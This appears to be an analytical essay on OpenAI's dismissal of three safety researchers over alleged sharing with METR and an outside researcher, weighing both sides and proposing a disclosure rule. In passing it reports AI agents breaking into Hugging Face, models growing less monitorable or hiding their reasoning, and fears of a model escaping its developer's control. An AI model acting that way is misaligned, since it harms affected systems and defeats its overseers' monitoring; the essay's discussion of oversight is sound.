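The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, which the newspaper did not name. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, attributes that allegation to people who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI said in a statement that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not mention any outside organisation.

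The Journal initially named nobody, then added the three names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not tell the press about their dismissal. If so, the news was either a leak or what Pozen calls a plant.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promises to outside assessors, keep its models monitorable and let its researchers continue talking to the wider field. Each also posted a short account on X.

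OpenAI wrote the next morning that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

On 22 October, the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They had set the messages to disappear. According to Free Press Journal, this happened in September, and OpenAI suspected the three of passing Greenblatt details of its model designs. It is unclear whether the chats confirmed this suspicion.

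### What each researcher says

The press usually describes the three dismissals as one event, but the researchers describe quite different conduct.

Korbak had helped investigate why Astra-class models were less monitorable than earlier ones. He was also METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR.

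That is a good answer to anyone who thinks he should not have talked to METR at all, but a weaker one to the accusation he reports, which concerned how he did it. He might have sent a file that METR was not cleared to see, or used an app the company didn't allow. Korbak and colleagues wrote that nothing like this investigation had happened before, that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. This is believable, since few companies have a procedure for responding when their agents break into another company. But he can hardly defend particular messages in public if OpenAI has never told him which ones it objected to.

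Balesni worked on commitments among several AI companies to keep their models monitorable. One company can't easily do this alone, because if it gives up a design that makes models stronger but harder to monitor, a rival can adopt the design and overtake it. Agreeing on a limit also makes it harder to keep secrets, since the companies have to describe what they are agreeing not to build.

According to the researchers, Balesni discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. This account is more credible than a vague appeal to custom because the people he names could confirm or deny most of it. But the letter refers to an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, and they could have supported it without approving each document. He also seems to have decided for himself which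 details were sensitive, as Aschenbrenner did.

Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In her account, which involves no one outside OpenAI, an executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

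If that is the whole story, it is hard to see why she lost her job. She made a small mistake that the company had made likely, and she reported it at once, as a company should want. But she may not know everything OpenAI held against her. The records should settle the matter, since they would show when she asked IT to remove the access, how many of the executive's emails she opened and how quickly she reported it. They would support her account if she opened one email and reported it promptly, but not if she opened dozens.

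### OpenAI's case

According to Riley, OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. This is the best part of its case. Somebody who studies whether a model hides its reasoning has to know how the model works, including things OpenAI would not tell most of its staff, and the company can watch only some of what these people do. If it stops trusting them, it must either take away their access, which makes the job impossible, or let them go.

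OpenAI also says it found a pattern of misconduct, and told Forlini that this included a number of policy violations. A pattern is more serious than one careless email, because someone who repeatedly breaks a rule has probably decided that it doesn't apply to them rather than simply misread it.

The disappearing messages fit this argument well. If a researcher who knows the design of an unreleased model talks to an outsider through an app that erases messages and that the company can't log, the company can't confirm that its secrets are safe, even if the researcher shared none. Ding copied files for a year before Google noticed, and Google could reconstruct what he took only because it had logs. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry about espionage. Free Press Journal reported that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

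A well-meaning safety researcher may believe that a detail is harmless when a rival could combine it with others to work out how a model was built. If OpenAI excused people who broke the rules for the sake of safety, anyone who sincerely believed in a cause could exempt themselves too.

OpenAI denies that it was punishing dissent. Chan quotes the company as writing that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that monitorability was fragile and getting worse, so the company does not seem to have forbidden that opinion. The researchers' letter also mentions a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and there is no sign that the company punished them as a group.

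But OpenAI has withheld nearly everything an outsider would need to assess its case, including what information was involved, who received it, which written policies the three broke, and whether any harm resulted. Its statement of 9 October did not mention Signal. According to EconoTimes, the Journal later reported that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, although Korbak says the company gave him METR as the reason.

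Some of this silence is reasonable. Companies seldom explain dismissals, partly to avoid lawsuits, and OpenAI can't describe a secret in detail without revealing it. It could still say what kind of material was involved and publish the relevant rule. The researchers have already discussed their own cases in public, so their privacy is now a weak reason to refuse.

Disappearing messages are also weaker evidence than they seem. Many people who work on security turn them on for every conversation in case their phone is stolen. The setting would be stronger evidence if the researchers had turned it on only for Greenblatt, or only after the inquiry began. OpenAI should also ask whether managers used Signal for work, because staff have little reason to take seriously a ban that managers ignore.

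### Did they leak the Astra story?

All three deny being The Information's source and say they don't know who was. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse them of it. They were natural suspects because they knew the subject well and had campaigned inside the company to keep models readable, but the same was true of other people who worked on Astra.

They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This makes sense, since a rival that learns that a less readable design made Astra stronger has more reason to copy the design and less reason to promise not to. But someone else with the same worries might have gambled that public anger would force OpenAI to abandon the technique, so the argument makes it less likely that they leaked the information but doesn't rule them out.

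If OpenAI began by looking for The Information's source and ended by dismissing people for something else, the inquiry followed much the same course as Aschenbrenner's case. Even if the second offence is real, the company might not have dismissed anyone for it alone. The researchers also mention rumours about a leaked board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to reply.

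### Does permission to work with METR cover every file?

OpenAI and Korbak could agree on almost every fact and still disagree about whether he broke a rule. OpenAI had assigned him to help METR, but it is much less clear whether that assignment permitted him to send each item he sent.

Suppose METR asks for the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one line in them reveals the size of an unreleased model. METR needs the logs for its work but not that line, and nobody has considered whether METR may see it. On a broad reading of Korbak's permission, he may send whatever the investigation reasonably requires, including logs that contain the line. On a narrow reading, someone has to approve each file, and he should have waited for that approval.

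The narrow reading protects secrets, but it slows the investigation and can undermine it. If managers approve every document, the assessor sees only what they are willing to show about their own company. The broad reading gives the assessor more independence, but it leaves one employee to decide which secrets are safe to share. Because that employee also wants the investigation to succeed, they will probably share too much at times.

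Even a careful person would break a narrow rule eventually. If a contact sent an assessor 300 items over a summer, with an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging each one, the expected number of violations would be three, and there would be about an 80 percent chance of at least two. A company could honestly call that a pattern, although it would show only that the contact had sent a lot of files. This calculation does not apply to messages that someone deliberately hid. To tell carelessness from volume, OpenAI would need to compare the number of violations with the number of items sent and with the record of others who do similar work.

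The three researchers say they followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both may be right if the written policy was strict and people routinely ignored it. In that case, it would have been sensible for OpenAI to tell everyone that it would now enforce the policy, and to dismiss only people who broke it afterwards. Employees who concealed their actions have a weaker claim to this second chance, because people who rely on a custom usually have no need to hide it.

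OpenAI had brought METR in, so Korbak clearly had permission to talk to it about the incident. Greenblatt's position is different. Greenblatt has worked at Redwood, which helped test OpenAI's monitoring, but it is unclear whether Greenblatt took part in that test or had an agreement with OpenAI. Permission to show an organisation one system wouldn't extend to telling one of its researchers about the design of Astra. However, two safety researchers can discuss monitorability at length without mentioning anything secret.

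### A rule that would settle it

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess". A useful rule would have to classify material as well as people. It might look like this:

| Material | Assessor with a contract | Other outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Published work and general opinions | Free to discuss | Free to discuss |
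| Logs and test results from an incident | The contact may share them and keeps a record | A manager approves each item |
| Designs of unreleased models | A manager approves each item | Not allowed |
| Model weights | Use only on the company's machines | Not allowed |

The rule would also have to name the apps staff may use, and those apps would keep copies. It should give managers a deadline for answering, perhaps one working day, because people are most tempted to go around a process when nobody answers them. An assessor that disagrees with a refusal should be able to appeal to the board's safety committee and to say in its report that the company withheld something. Otherwise, managers could use the approval step to hide bad news.

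With such a rule and a record of what was sent, an investigator could check Korbak's and Balesni's conduct file by file. The rule would have mattered little in Wang's case, which depends on email access.

OpenAI's principles of 22 September came too late to guide most of its work with METR, which had published its report in August. The principles also describe what access an assessor can expect, but not which files an employee should send. If OpenAI had staff rules that covered this, publishing them would greatly strengthen its claim that its policies were clear.

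### Could SB 53 apply?

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, was in force by the time of the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni probably count as employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang may too, because a safety case is an assessment of risk.

The law would still do little to protect the conversations that seem to have led to the researchers' dismissal. Neither METR nor Greenblatt is on its list of permitted recipients, and the researchers describe the conversations as ordinary collaboration, not as reports of a danger or a violation. OpenAI chose METR to investigate a serious incident, yet an employee who told METR about a catastrophic risk would have less protection than one who told a manager.

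Balesni might have a better claim based on what he told board members and executives. If he warned them that a less readable model could escape OpenAI's control, and he had reasonable grounds to expect harm on the scale the law requires, his warning could qualify. The Hugging Face break-in makes an escape easier to imagine, but its harm fell far short of 50 casualties, and a general worry that monitorability is declining is probably too vague. He would have a stronger claim if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to preserve monitorability and he had reported that it was breaking that promise.

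If he showed that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The Signal chats might be enough to prove this if the company had dismissed other people for similar chats, but not if it had only given them a reminder. A lawsuit would also let his lawyers demand the investigation records that the public has not seen.

In October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. That promise would go further than SB 53. Without limits it would be too broad, because almost any detail of how a model works could count as safety information. A promise that covered only information shared with approved assessors, and excluded weights and designs, would be easier to keep.

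### Fear among staff, and METR's access

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI announced and explained the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. Wang warned people still at OpenAI in a post on X that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

This is plausible, but it is thin evidence. The three had left the company by then, they have an interest in making the dismissals look harmful, and they did not quote anyone who had stopped speaking up, though frightened employees are unlikely to agree to be quoted. Forlini reports that people at OpenAI kept arguing about the dismissals, which suggests that staff were still willing to disagree about some things. They may have been willing to argue with colleagues but not to send a file to METR.

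Much of the harm could come from staff not knowing what they are allowed to share. A clear rule against disclosing designs would let researchers talk freely about everything else. If they know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outsiders, or over an email, they have to guess, and it is safest to send nothing. OpenAI could test for this by comparing how much its staff share with assessors before and after September, or by letting an outside organisation survey staff anonymously.

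The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR or narrow METR's access. There is no clear evidence that it did either. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in late October that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would share more in the coming weeks, but it gave no date. The contracts could give assessors firmer rights than they had over the summer, or they could limit what staff may tell assessors. Altman's promise of access like an employee's would be a good standard for judging the contracts.

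Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies currently have sole control over which of their safety failures become public. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself and METR published its own findings. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it in, and OpenAI can refuse next time. An assessor that needs the company's permission depends heavily on employees who are willing to answer its questions fully.

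### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Also in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning that drew more than 100 million views. It is unclear whether he disclosed anything confidential, or how Anthropic responded.

An employee can warn the public in this way without revealing secrets. "I think this company is moving too fast" is an opinion, and Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement terms to silence such criticism. But a former employee who described an unreleased model could still be breaching confidentiality.

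Resigning first also takes away the company's easiest punishment, which is firing. But the employee gives up a salary and any unvested shares, and can no longer see what the company does next or argue against it from inside.

Korbak and Balesni had tried to work from inside by talking to a few specialists who could understand the details. Such conversations reach far fewer people than a public warning, but they can be much more informative. METR could ask OpenAI for the logs, while most people who saw Coxon's warning had no way to check it.
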